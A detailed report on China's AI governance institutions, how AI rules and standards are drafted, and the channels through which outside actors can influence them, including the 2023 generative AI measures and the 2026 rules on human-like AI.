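# AI policy and advocacy inside China: institutions, constraints and channels of influence

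## The Party and state bodies that govern AI in China

China has no ministry for artificial intelligence (AI) and has so far regulated it without a general AI law. More than ten Party and government bodies share the work. Senior committees set the direction, ministries and agencies write the rules, and institutes beneath them draft technical standards and test models. All of them belong to the party-state, the single system formed by the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. People abroad who want to understand or change Chinese AI rules need to know which of these bodies make decisions and which mainly meet with visitors.

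### Party, commissions and ministries

The State Council, a cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, supervises the ministries, and the National People's Congress passes laws. The Party ranks above both. Its top leaders sit on the Politburo, and the most senior of them form its Standing Committee under Xi Jinping. The Party steers ministries through its own committees inside each one and through central commissions, groups of senior leaders that each oversee one policy field. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, places the real political power in these Party channels. He wrote his guide, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026.

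An existing agency can serve as the office that does a Party commission's daily work, so the same officials serve both Party and state. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is also the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) serves as the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission.

Four men matter most for AI at the level above the ministries. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and the fifth-ranking member of the Standing Committee, chairs the cyberspace commission, a post Xi once held. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, ranks sixth. He chairs the science and technology commission and also oversees economic planning and public finance. He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, handles finance and the trade talks with the United States. Zhang Guoqing, also a vice premier and Politburo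 member, oversees industry and state-owned firms. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which profiles these leaders, describes this division of portfolios as Xi's deliberate effort to balance his senior colleagues against one another and keep AI out of any single chain of command. This is an interpretation of Xi's motives, and much of the overlap would exist without a plan because AI cuts across so many older portfolios.

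Policy documents come in layers that match these ranks. The State Council issues broad plans, such as the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the "AI+" initiative of 2025, which promotes the use of AI across the economy. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) calls such plans "wish lists" because they set goals but leave the means to others. Ministries decide on the means, and provinces and cities then adapt them, sometimes leniently. For example, companies in special high-tech zones, including 17 national AI pilot zones, may sidestep certain regulations. Ministries and agencies in the middle layer have issued almost every AI regulation so far.

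According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, Party leaders hardly watch the details of AI rules. They find that technical and economic concerns drive the rules, and that the slogans in the documents mostly signal loyalty. Sheehan agrees that the bodies above the ministries give direction and approval but seldom get involved in the specific requirements. This is easier to accept for factory robots than for chatbots, because the details of a rule about what a chatbot may say on politics are themselves ideological.

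### Two meanings of one word

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may mean a product that does not harm its users, a network that resists hackers, or a stable political order. Qiao-Franco and van Beek point out that Xi's use of the word includes national security, as in his 2015 remark that security guarantees development and development is the purpose of security. A translator who picks one English word can make the same committee sound like a scientific safety body or a security agency. Sheehan keeps both words when he translates the name of one new standards group, the "AI Safety/Security Working Group".

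China's first AI rules focused on content security, a narrow sense of *anquan* that means controlling politically or socially forbidden output. Between 2022 and 2023 the CAC introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Sheehan argues that their core purpose was to keep the new tools from disrupting existing controls on online speech. Over roughly two years, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have since widened their focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways people can no longer correct or stop.

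Content security remains a concern, though the pressure has eased a little. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) suggests that this may be partly because a chatbot's forbidden answer reaches one person, while a forbidden social media post can reach millions. No regulator has confirmed this explanation.

### Outsiders, and what influence can mean

In this report, an outside actor is a government, company, foundation, non-governmental organisation, university or individual based outside mainland China that tries to affect policy or practice there. Advocacy is any attempt to do so, from a technical comment on a draft standard to a public campaign.

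Chinese officials need advice on AI because the subject is new and technical, though they face no competitive elections and no independent lobby group can punish them for ignoring its advice. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe several ways they get it. Ministries hold public consultations and private discussions, and commission research reports from universities. Scientists and executives sit on expert committees. Well-placed scholars can send recommendations upwards in the hope of a *pishi* (批示), a leader's written comment on a memo, which subordinates treat as an instruction. Companies lobby directly, and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members include foreign firms, sends officials regular reports on what the industry needs.

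Few foreigners can use these channels, but many know someone who can. Chinese academics and company researchers meet their foreign peers more often than officials do, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek think shared concerns help explain why Chinese and foreign AI rules are similar in places. The inference is reasonable but weakly supported, since specialists who read the same papers could reach the same conclusions independently. Influence here may amount to a changed clause in a draft, a safety test that a laboratory adopts, or a risk that enters official vocabulary. Sheehan expects such domestic measures to matter more, for now, than any agreement between the US and China.

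Diplomats sort the meetings themselves into tracks:

- **Track 1** brings officials together. The AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in 2026 is an example.
- **Track 1.5** mixes officials with private experts. The US-China Political Dialogue held in Beijing in November 2026 fits the description, although its hosts did not use the term. According to News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026), the Party's International Department took part through its head, Liu Haixing, alongside Chinese agencies, think tanks and universities, American party representatives and business people.
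- **Track 2** involves private experts only. Scott Singer, Sheehan's co-author, convenes such meetings between American and Chinese AI specialists.

Chinese participants described as "private" may still have ties to the government. A professor at a state university or a researcher at a ministry's institute may attend in a personal capacity and still write for officials the following week. Many foreign participants attend because of these ties.

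### How the lead changed hands

The agency leading on AI has changed with the leadership's view of China's position. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which leaders favour growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten control when they feel strong. MOST led under the 2017 plan, a period of subsidies and light regulation in which the CAC played only a marginal part. The CAC took over from 2020, as recommendation algorithms came to determine what hundreds of millions of people read and bought. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese leaders saw that their companies had fallen behind just as growth was slowing and youth unemployment was climbing towards 21.3 percent. They turned to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency.

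In 2023, the Party reorganised the bodies that run science and technology. It revived the Central Science and Technology Commission, made Ding Xuexiang its chair and placed its office inside MOST. The minister, Yin Hejun, directs that office. The change moved science strategy from a State Council ministry to a Party commission. MOST gave up peripheral duties, such as agricultural research, to concentrate on long-range planning, technologies where foreign suppliers could cut China off, and reform of the research system. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry should now resemble the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the American president. He doubts the parallel is exact, because MOST still hands out research money.

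The change brought MOST closer to the top leaders but reduced its role in rule-making. MOST had led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of sensitive research, including AI research, but when the final regulation came out in 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was in charge of it. MOST is still the natural ministry to approach about AI's long-term direction, but comments on a particular regulation are better directed to other bodies.

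The National Data Administration, a second new body created in 2023, sits under the NDRC. Until then, the CAC had led data policy and had mostly restricted the use of data. The new agency is meant to turn data into an economic resource. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan guesses may have been a political compromise. Progress has been slow because large technology firms guard data that earns them money.

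### Who does what

The bodies that matter most for AI differ in their powers, in the leaders above them and in how often they deal with foreigners.

| Body | Power over AI | Senior leader above it | Dealings with foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Writes and enforces binding rules; clears generative AI services | Cai Qi | Conferences, companies and some governments; little on model testing |
| TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Writes the technical standards behind the CAC's rules | Cai Qi, through the CAC | Has published a major AI framework in English |
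| NDRC | Plans, funds and coordinates; leads on AI+ | Ding Xuexiang formally, He Lifeng through personal ties | A place in the 2024 talks with the United States |
| MOST | Advises top leaders; funds research | Ding Xuexiang | International summits |
| MIIT | Governs industrial uses; co-signs the CAC's rules | Zhang Guoqing | A place in the 2024 talks |
| CAICT, MIIT's think tank and testing body | Tests products; supplies technical advice | Zhang Guoqing, through MIIT | Through China's network of AI safety institutes |
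| Foreign ministry, arms control department | Coordinates AI diplomacy; no power over domestic rules | Wang Yi, foreign minister | Its main business |
| Ministry of Public Security | Polices network security and cybercrime | Cai Qi, indirectly | Little public record on AI |
| Ministry of State Security | Handles intelligence; helps to test for cyber vulnerabilities | Cai Qi, indirectly | Little public record on AI |

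The CAC's power rests on its ability to block generative AI services from being offered to the public. Companies must first register each service and pass a security assessment. Singer and Sheehan count 64 services registered in 2023 and 238 more in 2024. Zhuang Rongwen, who has headed the agency since 2018, also directs the cyberspace commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department.

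The CAC has more foreign contacts than its reputation suggests. In the early 2010s it dealt extensively with American technology companies that still hoped to enter China. It hosts the World Internet Conference at Wuzhen, where Premier Li Qiang spoke to about 1,800 participants in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026). Zhuang chairs the conference organisation, and Zawya's *The 2026 World Internet Conference Asia-Pacific Summit Concludes Successfully* (2026) lists Francis Gurry, a former head of the World Intellectual Property Organization, as its vice chairman. The organisation's specialist AI committee, which the CAC set up in 2024, includes executives from IBM, SAP and Cisco.

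Radio Tavisupleba's *ჩინეთის „ინტერნეტის ცენზორი“ თბილისსა და ბაქოში* reports that Zhuang met ministers in Georgia and Azerbaijan in April 2026 to discuss AI, data centres, cybersecurity and deepfakes. It also mentions a 2019 agreement with Russia's media regulator on "prohibited information". These contacts qualify Sheehan's view of the CAC as largely domestic but don't overturn it, since his point concerned technical and regulatory talks with foreign officials. A courtesy call about data centres involves much less technical exchange than a discussion of how to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

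TC260, which sits under the CAC, turns general duties into requirements that a company's engineers can check. It issued the AI Safety Governance Framework with CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. The framework's second version, released in September 2025, addresses extreme risks. Sheehan expects TC260's new AI working group to become a central place for official thinking about those risks, but the group is too new for anyone to be sure.

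The NDRC's role is the hardest to describe because part of it has never been public. It was the second signatory of the 2023 generative AI regulation, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and in China the order of signatures is one measure of rank. The State Council has also made it responsible for carrying out AI+. Sheehan also claims that the top leadership asked the NDRC after ChatGPT's release to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, but he has pieced this together from outside and admits that the mechanism is unclear. He has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but could not confirm it.

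Asia Society instead describes temporary task forces with staff borrowed from other ministries, and a reported leading group on semiconductors with an AI branch under Huang Ru, an NDRC vice-chair. Both accounts could be true, but no published document supports either, and how well the coordination works is unknown.

Outsiders similarly do not know whether Ding Xuexiang or He Lifeng, the two leaders above the NDRC, prevails when they disagree. Ding has the formal portfolio, but He Lifeng ran the commission before he became a vice premier, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now.

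MIIT co-signs the CAC's rules and governs the use of AI in industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) does much of its technical work. CAICT's researchers also advise MOST through an expert committee on AI governance, and the academy belongs to CnAISDA, the association of institutes that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Foreign specialists are therefore far more likely to meet someone from CAICT than the minister it advises. Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe MIIT and MOST as leaning towards lighter rules and the CAC towards stricter ones, and in 2025 they predicted that the economic slowdown would favour the two ministries. The slowdown did shift the balance of influence, but Sheehan's later evidence suggests that the NDRC gained most.

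The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department holds the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The ministry has a large public role. Wang Yi signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The ministry has less influence at home, where it has neither the rank nor the budget to direct the CAC or the NDRC. It relies on outside scholars for technical knowledge, especially those at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

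Asia Society counts parts of China's security apparatus among the more powerful and less visible actors in AI policy. The Ministry of Public Security regulates company networks through its Cybersecurity Protection Bureau, under a scheme that grades systems and sets duties according to grade. The Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities. Both ministries formally answer to the Party's political and legal affairs commission, and Cai Qi has a further connection to them through the Central National Security Commission. Asia Society also notes that China's civilian testing institutes do not seem to have the links with the police that they would need to examine models under classified conditions. The armed forces follow commercial AI through a separate channel under the Central Military Commission.

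### New names since May 2026

Within four months in 2026, the State Council changed deputies at all four main civilian AI agencies. On 25 May the state news agency Xinhua announced in *China's State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026) that Zhang Yunming had left his post as vice minister at MIIT. On 5 June, according to Xinhua's *State Council appoints, removes officials* (2026), Liu Sushe left the NDRC and Chen Jiachang left MOST. Three weeks later Xinhua reported that Yue Xiuhu had become a deputy head of the NDRC and Zhang Guangjun a vice minister at MOST. On 20 September it reported that Zhang Yongjun had replaced Niu Yibing as a deputy director of the CAC and that Yu Xiaohui had become a vice minister at MIIT.

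Yu's promotion may be the most significant. Yu has the same name as CAICT's long-serving president. Xinhua's notice contains no biographies, so the identification is an inference, but if they are the same person, a man who ran the country's best-known AI testing body is now in the ministry's leadership. The notices do not list portfolios either, so outsiders cannot tell from them whether Liu or Yue had anything to do with the working group that Sheehan heard about.

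There is more continuity at the top. Trivium China's *CAC chief sharpens the focus on critical-infrastructure security* (2026) shows Zhuang still heading the CAC in June. Ding Xuexiang attended the October launch of the National Data Group, a state-owned company, according to the Russian-language report *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026). The company takes on the commercial side of the national data market, while the National Data Administration remains responsible for policy and regulation, according to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*.

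### Access and power

Sheehan concludes from his charts that the Chinese officials and experts best placed to deal with Americans often lack real power inside the system, while those who have power often lack the experience or the wish to engage. Diplomats in the foreign ministry's arms control department, for example, can meet foreigners often but cannot change the rules on model testing. CAC officials can change those rules, but they have few occasions to discuss them with foreign counterparts and, in an agency tied to propaganda work, little reason to seek such meetings.

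Asia Society describes a related problem, the "expertise-authority gap", meaning that people who know how to test advanced models seldom have the authority to act on the results. Washington has the same gap, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. Experts in China tend to be accessible because scientists publish abroad and attend conferences. CAICT's researchers and the Tsinghua scholars are therefore easy to reach and pleasant to talk to, which can mislead a visitor about how much has been achieved.

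Sheehan would match the body to the subject, taking questions of mandatory testing to the CAC, broad AI policy to the NDRC, and industrial standards to MIIT. His advice is for the American government, which can at least ask for a particular counterpart. Foundations and universities have less choice and will usually start with an expert at an institute. It helps them to know which officials receive that expert's memos, but the formal organization chart shows this only partly.

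He Lifeng is the clearest exception. He has rank, a network inside the NDRC and years of negotiation with American officials, and Sheehan considered him the most logical counterpart to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. The two governments came to the same view. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that the AI dialogue would sit under the trade mechanism that He and Bessent lead, as Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports. But He Lifeng's experience with foreigners is in tariffs and finance, so he will depend on the CAC, MOST and the institutes to brief him on what a frontier model can do and how to test one.

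## How an AI rule is drafted, and where outsiders can comment

The officials who write AI rules depend on expert advice, which gives people outside government several chances to shape a rule. Public comment is the only one open to everybody, and it usually comes after officials have chosen the problem to address, the lead agency and most of the duties to impose.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the process as a "policy funnel" with four layers. A new product or a scandal creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks debate remedies in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", and the bureaucracy turns some of their proposals into rules. Sheehan cautions that in practice proposals move back and forth between the layers. He built the model by tracing the terms and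 clauses of finished regulations back to their origins, so it is better at explaining the ideas that succeeded than those officials rejected.

### Before there is a draft

The rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide which posts or news stories a user sees, began with a December 2016 interview. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. The *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. Its website published attacks on such apps on three consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

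The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms for public comment in August 2021. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) shows that the core of the rules came from a much earlier Party decision that companies must answer for what their algorithms promote. Commenters could still discuss how companies should be held responsible.

AI policy is more open to argument than policy in many other fields. Sheehan attributes this to the subject being technical and new, since ministries and state-owned firms have not spent decades defending privileges in it. But few participants will contradict Party ideology, and a proposal that goes against Xi's stated wishes has no chance.

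In September 2020, an article in *Renwu*, a magazine owned by a state publishing house, showed how much an outsider to the bureaucracy can achieve at this stage. "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System" was a long investigation of riders who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet delivery times set by the algorithms of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held 98 percent of the food-delivery market. It drew on years of surveys by Chinese labour sociologists, including Sun Ping and Zheng Guanghai. The article went viral, and state media took up the riders' cause.

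In July 2021 the State Council called on platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay, and seven agencies told them to stop using "the strictest algorithm". In August the CAC included protections for workers' pay and rest in its draft algorithm rules, which took effect in final form in March 2022. Advisers who worked on the draft told Sheehan that the article and the outcry had led to these provisions. This is unusually direct evidence of influence because it comes from people involved in the drafting. It also supports trying to influence a rule early, since the labour provisions were already in the draft when public comment opened.

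The riders themselves had no such access. Police often detained the leaders of their strikes and arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021. Meituan later said in a public filing that its system calculates four delivery times and picks the longest, but anecdotal evidence Sheehan found suggests the work is still gruelling.

Companies also try to influence rules before officials draft them. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report that called "deepfake" an unscientific label for AI-generated media and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term state media had never used. In January 2022 the term appeared in the title of a CAC draft. Sheehan could not establish whether Tencent lobbied for it or officials simply picked it up, and he thinks its adoption may have hurt the company. Regulators had been worried mainly about face-swapping, but the report described a much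 wider range of products, and the CAC's rules covered them too.

### Who writes the text

The CAC knows a great deal about controlling online content but less about AI engineering and law. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sheehan cites, its officials understood so little of the technical detail at one early meeting that ByteDance's staff had to explain it with metaphors. The agency therefore consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation. Some offer general advice at a workshop or write a commissioned report, while others draft parts of the regulation. There may be a formal drafting group, though the CAC does not always publish its membership.

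Technical bodies help test ideas before they become binding. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance led by CAICT to set up a committee on AI and online content. The committee ran workshops for companies and academics, drafted a self-discipline pledge, and asked companies to describe their deepfake software and send in recommendations. Some of this work became a voluntary certification scheme for news algorithms, which gave an early sign of what the binding rules would contain.

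The CAC has a dozen or more bureaus, and which experts are consulted on a rule depends partly on which bureau leads the drafting. The final text does not name the lead bureau, but Sheehan infers it from the address given for public comments. He attributes the algorithm rules to the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law and the 2023 draft on generative AI to the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau. The comment address for the 2026 rules on human-like AI suggests that the Network Management Technology Bureau led that work. Outsiders who want to reach the scholars behind a rule could start by finding out whom the lead bureau usually consults.

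A finished draft goes first to the other bureaus of the CAC and then to other ministries. The public sees it only after both rounds. The CAC then revises the draft and sends it to the ministries again, and some of them sign the final version.

This last round makes it hard to tell who caused a change. China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, did not sign the 2021 draft rules on algorithms but did sign the final version, which added a clause against using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks the regulator most likely asked for the clause. Someone who had read only the two published texts could have mistaken it for a response to public comments.

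### Public comment and foreign firms

The CAC opened its consultation on human-like AI with a notice on 27 December 2025. The public could email comments to a dedicated address or post them to the responsible bureau in Beijing, with the name of the draft on the envelope. The deadline was 25 January 2026, 29 days later. The notice contained no questionnaire and no promise to answer or publish comments.

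The notice did not restrict comments to Chinese citizens or companies either. A foreign firm or a chamber of commerce could write to the same address as anyone else. A firm that deals with the CAC on other matters may prefer a joint submission through a chamber, so that no single member appears to be complaining. But a month is short if lawyers must translate the draft, headquarters must agree on a position and the chamber must then reconcile its members' views. The workshops also take place before the notice is published, so a foreign firm that waits for it will miss them.

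Some foreign firms had good reason to comment on the draft. The Chinese law firm Han Kun pointed out in January 2026 that the draft did not distinguish between Chinese and foreign providers, and that its wording could cover services supplied to the Chinese public from abroad. It did not cover products for overseas users or a company's internal tools, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. SESEC, a European standards office in China, published an English summary of the draft, which let European companies decide in time whether to comment.

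A foreign member of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence can also raise a problem with the association. Its chances of success are probably better if a Chinese competitor has the same complaint.

### How the 2023 chatbot rules became milder

The CAC's first draft on generative AI, published on 11 April 2023, required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee this, because language models learn from vast amounts of web text and sometimes invent facts. Sheehan called the requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle. The draft set off a lively debate among Chinese scholars, companies and officials.

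Three months later the CAC and six other bodies issued a final text that he describes as significantly less restrictive. The draft had applied to those who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public. Han Kun's marked-up comparison shows that the drafters deleted the word for research and development from this article. The official Q&A on the measures confirmed that the rules did not cover companies, universities and institutes that developed or used the technology without offering it to the public in China. According to PwC's August 2023 commentary, the final version also dropped the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service, and added articles encouraging innovation and international exchange. Regulators kept the power to suspend a provider that refused to correct a violation.

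PwC said the drafters had fully absorbed the feedback, but it cited no submissions. The official explanation instead began with Xi's instruction to the Politburo to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. The leadership had already turned towards growth, so companies that asked for milder rules faced little resistance. Their comments may have mattered most in showing officials which articles to change.

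### The rules on human-like AI

The measures on human-like AI interaction services are a newer and fuller example. They deal with chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. The draft addressed addiction and other psychological harm. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), the main open question was whether the rules would cover only AI companions or nearly every chatbot.

The CAC issued the draft alone. The final text came out on 10 April 2026, about eleven weeks after comments closed, and took effect on 15 July. The NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator joined the CAC in issuing it (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The summary of the main changes below is based on the Chinese draft and the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text.

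| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Services that imitate human traits and interact emotionally with users | Only *continuous* emotional interaction; customer service, work, study and research tools are exempt if they do not offer it |
| Threats of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation; the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
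| Companionship for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; a guardian's consent for other human-like services under the age of 14 |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives or other people close to them | No such ban; guidance and clear risk warnings |
| Use of chats to train models | Separate consent for all chat data | Separate consent only for chat data that counts as sensitive personal information |
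| Serious safety risks | If a *user* poses one, restrict or cut off the user and report to the authorities | If the *service* poses one, restrict or stop it and keep records |
| Penalties | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension | The same, plus fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has suffered |

The most expensive requirement to be dropped was probably that a human take over any conversation in which a user spoke of suicide, because a popular service would have needed trained staff at all hours. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of the AI Safety in China newsletter from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, concludes that the final version removed requirements that industry would have struggled to meet at scale, a change Concordia had expected.

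Cost does not explain every cut, because a provider could have obeyed the ban on imitating an older user's relatives without hiring anyone, by refusing to offer such characters. The drafters may have decided that older users should be free to talk to simulated relatives, or they may have listened to companies that sell the service, but the texts do not show which.

Protection for children mostly became stricter. The ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors is new, as is a ban on content that might lead young users to copy dangerous behaviour, suffer extreme moods or pick up bad habits. Providers must also adapt their protections to different age groups. AI Safety in China reads this as requiring several modes, though the provision itself seems to describe a single minors' mode with protections that vary by age.

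Some protections for minors became weaker, however. Under the draft, a sixteen-year-old would have needed a guardian's consent to use any emotional companionship service. Under the final measures, a sixteen-year-old can use a chatbot friend without that consent, provided the service does not amount to a virtual intimate relationship. The final measures also omit guardians' right, included in the draft, to demand the deletion of a child's chat history.

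The CAC tightened the restrictions on political content. The final list of forbidden output adds incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. The drafters also removed a general aim of preventing "misuse and loss of control". The phrase was more of a slogan than a technical requirement in that sentence, but its removal matters to anyone counting mentions of loss of control in Chinese rules.

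### Who asked for the changes

Public sources contain more information about why the CAC acted than about who influenced its decisions. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that a CAC official spoke of growing concern about mental well-being. Han Kun cited media reports of extreme incidents involving human-like services, which had made regulation more urgent. Geopolitechs described a heated discussion of the draft in China's AI community. None of these accounts links a particular company, ministry or scholar to a particular change.

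Industry is the most likely source of the narrower scope and the removal of the human takeover requirement, because it gained most from both. But the NDRC and MIIT, which promote growth and industry, joined the rulemaking between the draft and the final text and could have asked for the same changes. Industry is unlikely to have proposed the new fines or the longer political list.

Consultation does not always make a rule milder, or change it much. AI Safety in China found the final measures on AI ethics reviews, which MIIT and nine other bodies issued in spring 2026, largely in line with their draft. One of the few changes made the measures stricter by removing the phrase "where conditions permit" from the requirement that institutions set up ethics committees.

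These comparisons show that Chinese drafts can change a good deal after publication, but not how much of the change came from public comment. To find out, a researcher would need the submissions themselves, to check whether requests from many commenters succeeded more often than requests from few, and whether companies succeeded more often than citizens. Without the submissions, the case for commenting rests only on the fact that officials have twice dropped or narrowed duties that developers would have found hard to carry out. There is better precedent for a comment that explains why an article will not work and suggests workable wording than for one that disputes the rule's purpose.

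### After the final text

Companies keep negotiating after a rule takes effect. The algorithm registry began as a database where they submitted basic information. After ChatGPT appeared, regulators began accepting a filing only once they were satisfied with the model, and Sheehan describes an informal back-and-forth over what was safe enough. Technical standards later provided numerical tests.

The final measures on human-like AI had become easier to obey on paper, but some of the largest companies still removed a popular feature rather than test what the rules allowed. The measures require a safety assessment when a provider launches a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. Before the July deadline, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent all shut down the feature that let users create their own chatbot characters, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*,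 a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). ByteDance's platform alone had hosted more than 8 million characters by May 2024. The Shanghai branch of the CAC shut down 14,000 chatbots. ASPI observes that users lost control over how a chatbot speaks to them, while the platforms gained it.

Scholars are already arguing for revisions. In a 2026 article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin argue that the measures define terms loosely, leave unclear which companies they regulate, and identify vulnerable users too narrowly. Dong and Wang want separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and would consider a user's mental condition as well as age. Chinese regulators often issue a rule quickly and replace or supplement it later, so criticism that comes too late to change one rule may still influence the next.

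### The AI law and the scholars' drafts

A national AI law would outrank all these measures. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft for the National People's Congress. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 AI Safety in China judged that the law was still under consideration but no longer urgent. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against it, one saying that conditions were "not ripe" and the other that a systematic law was "not advisable", on the grounds that legislation would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

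Three groups of legal scholars have written their own drafts of an AI law. The first came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in August 2023 and the second from the China University of Political Science and Law. Each runs to about 30 pages. A group at Nanjing University followed on 9 April 2026 with a 13-page "basic law", which sets out principles and leaves the details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has proposed three accompanying laws on risk, innovation and the public sector.

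These drafts have no official standing, but they are a useful form of advocacy in a system where officials sometimes ask outside experts to write parts of a regulation. A draft law has to specify who must do what, so it is easier to criticise or copy than an essay that recommends stronger safeguards in general terms. Publishing a draft can also keep people discussing the subject when the legislature has lost interest, and it lets the drafters show that they could help write the official rules.

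The drafts can also cover matters that a ministry is unlikely to raise on its own. Sheehan notes that China's existing AI rules protect citizens from companies without giving them the same protection from the party-state. The Nanjing draft includes four articles that limit the state's use of AI, and it would prohibit large-scale unlawful surveillance. Whoever defines "unlawful" would largely decide what that prohibition covers, but the draft at least puts the subject into legislative language.

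Zhou Hui, who led the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has used the debate to press for emergency powers. In an academic essay covered by AI Safety in China in late 2025, he cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival and proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He wants China to pass a comprehensive AI law soon and add this power as a further step. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but admits that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

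Foreign specialists can read his group's original proposal in English. Concordia AI organised the translation, which DigiChina published through Stanford University as *Translation* (2023), with a note that the proposal was an unofficial draft by scholars. A foreign lawyer who sees a flaw in one of its articles can write to the group now rather than wait for a consultation that the National People's Congress may never open.

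## Technical standards and safety testing

Companies need to know what their engineers must test, whether China passes an AI law or keeps issuing separate measures. The 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and offer a reliable service, but they do not specify how an engineer can determine when a model is ready for release. Technical standards do this by listing the risks to test for and setting sample sizes and pass marks.

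### From a legal duty to a pass mark

The main standard for chatbots, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how the standard turns the 2023 measures into criteria for testing a model before release. The standard lists 31 categories of risk, ranging from forbidden content and discrimination to commercial fairness and unreliable service.

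TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee under the CAC, had published numerical tests in 2024, in a guidance document with nearly the same title. Providers had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers checked the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90 percent had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5 percent of another sample of questions that it should answer, including some on China's political system, history and culture. This last test discourages providers from passing the others with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

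The letters "GB" mark a national standard, and "/T" means that it is only recommended. But a public chatbot needs the CAC's clearance, and few companies are likely to ignore the standard, since they would then have to convince the regulator in some other way that their model is safe.

### How TC260 makes a standard

A recommended standard starts with a project proposal from a company, an institute or a ministry. TC260 selects proposals and sends them to the Standardization Administration of China for approval. A drafting group then writes the text and discusses it with the relevant working group. The public normally gets at least 60 days to comment, about twice as long as the CAC allowed for its rules on human-like AI. After the drafters revise the text, TC260's members vote on it, and the national authorities publish it.

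Mandatory standards follow a stricter route. A government department must propose them, and they take effect on the authority of the State Council. World Trade Organization rules also require China to notify other members of a draft that departs from international standards and could significantly affect trade. A foreign government can therefore comment on behalf of a company that would rather not complain in its own name.

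TC260 also issues guidance that is not a national standard, such as practice guidelines and the AI Safety Governance Framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that updating the Framework yearly helps the CAC keep its influence over AI policy. This argument is consistent with the NDRC's rise since 2023.

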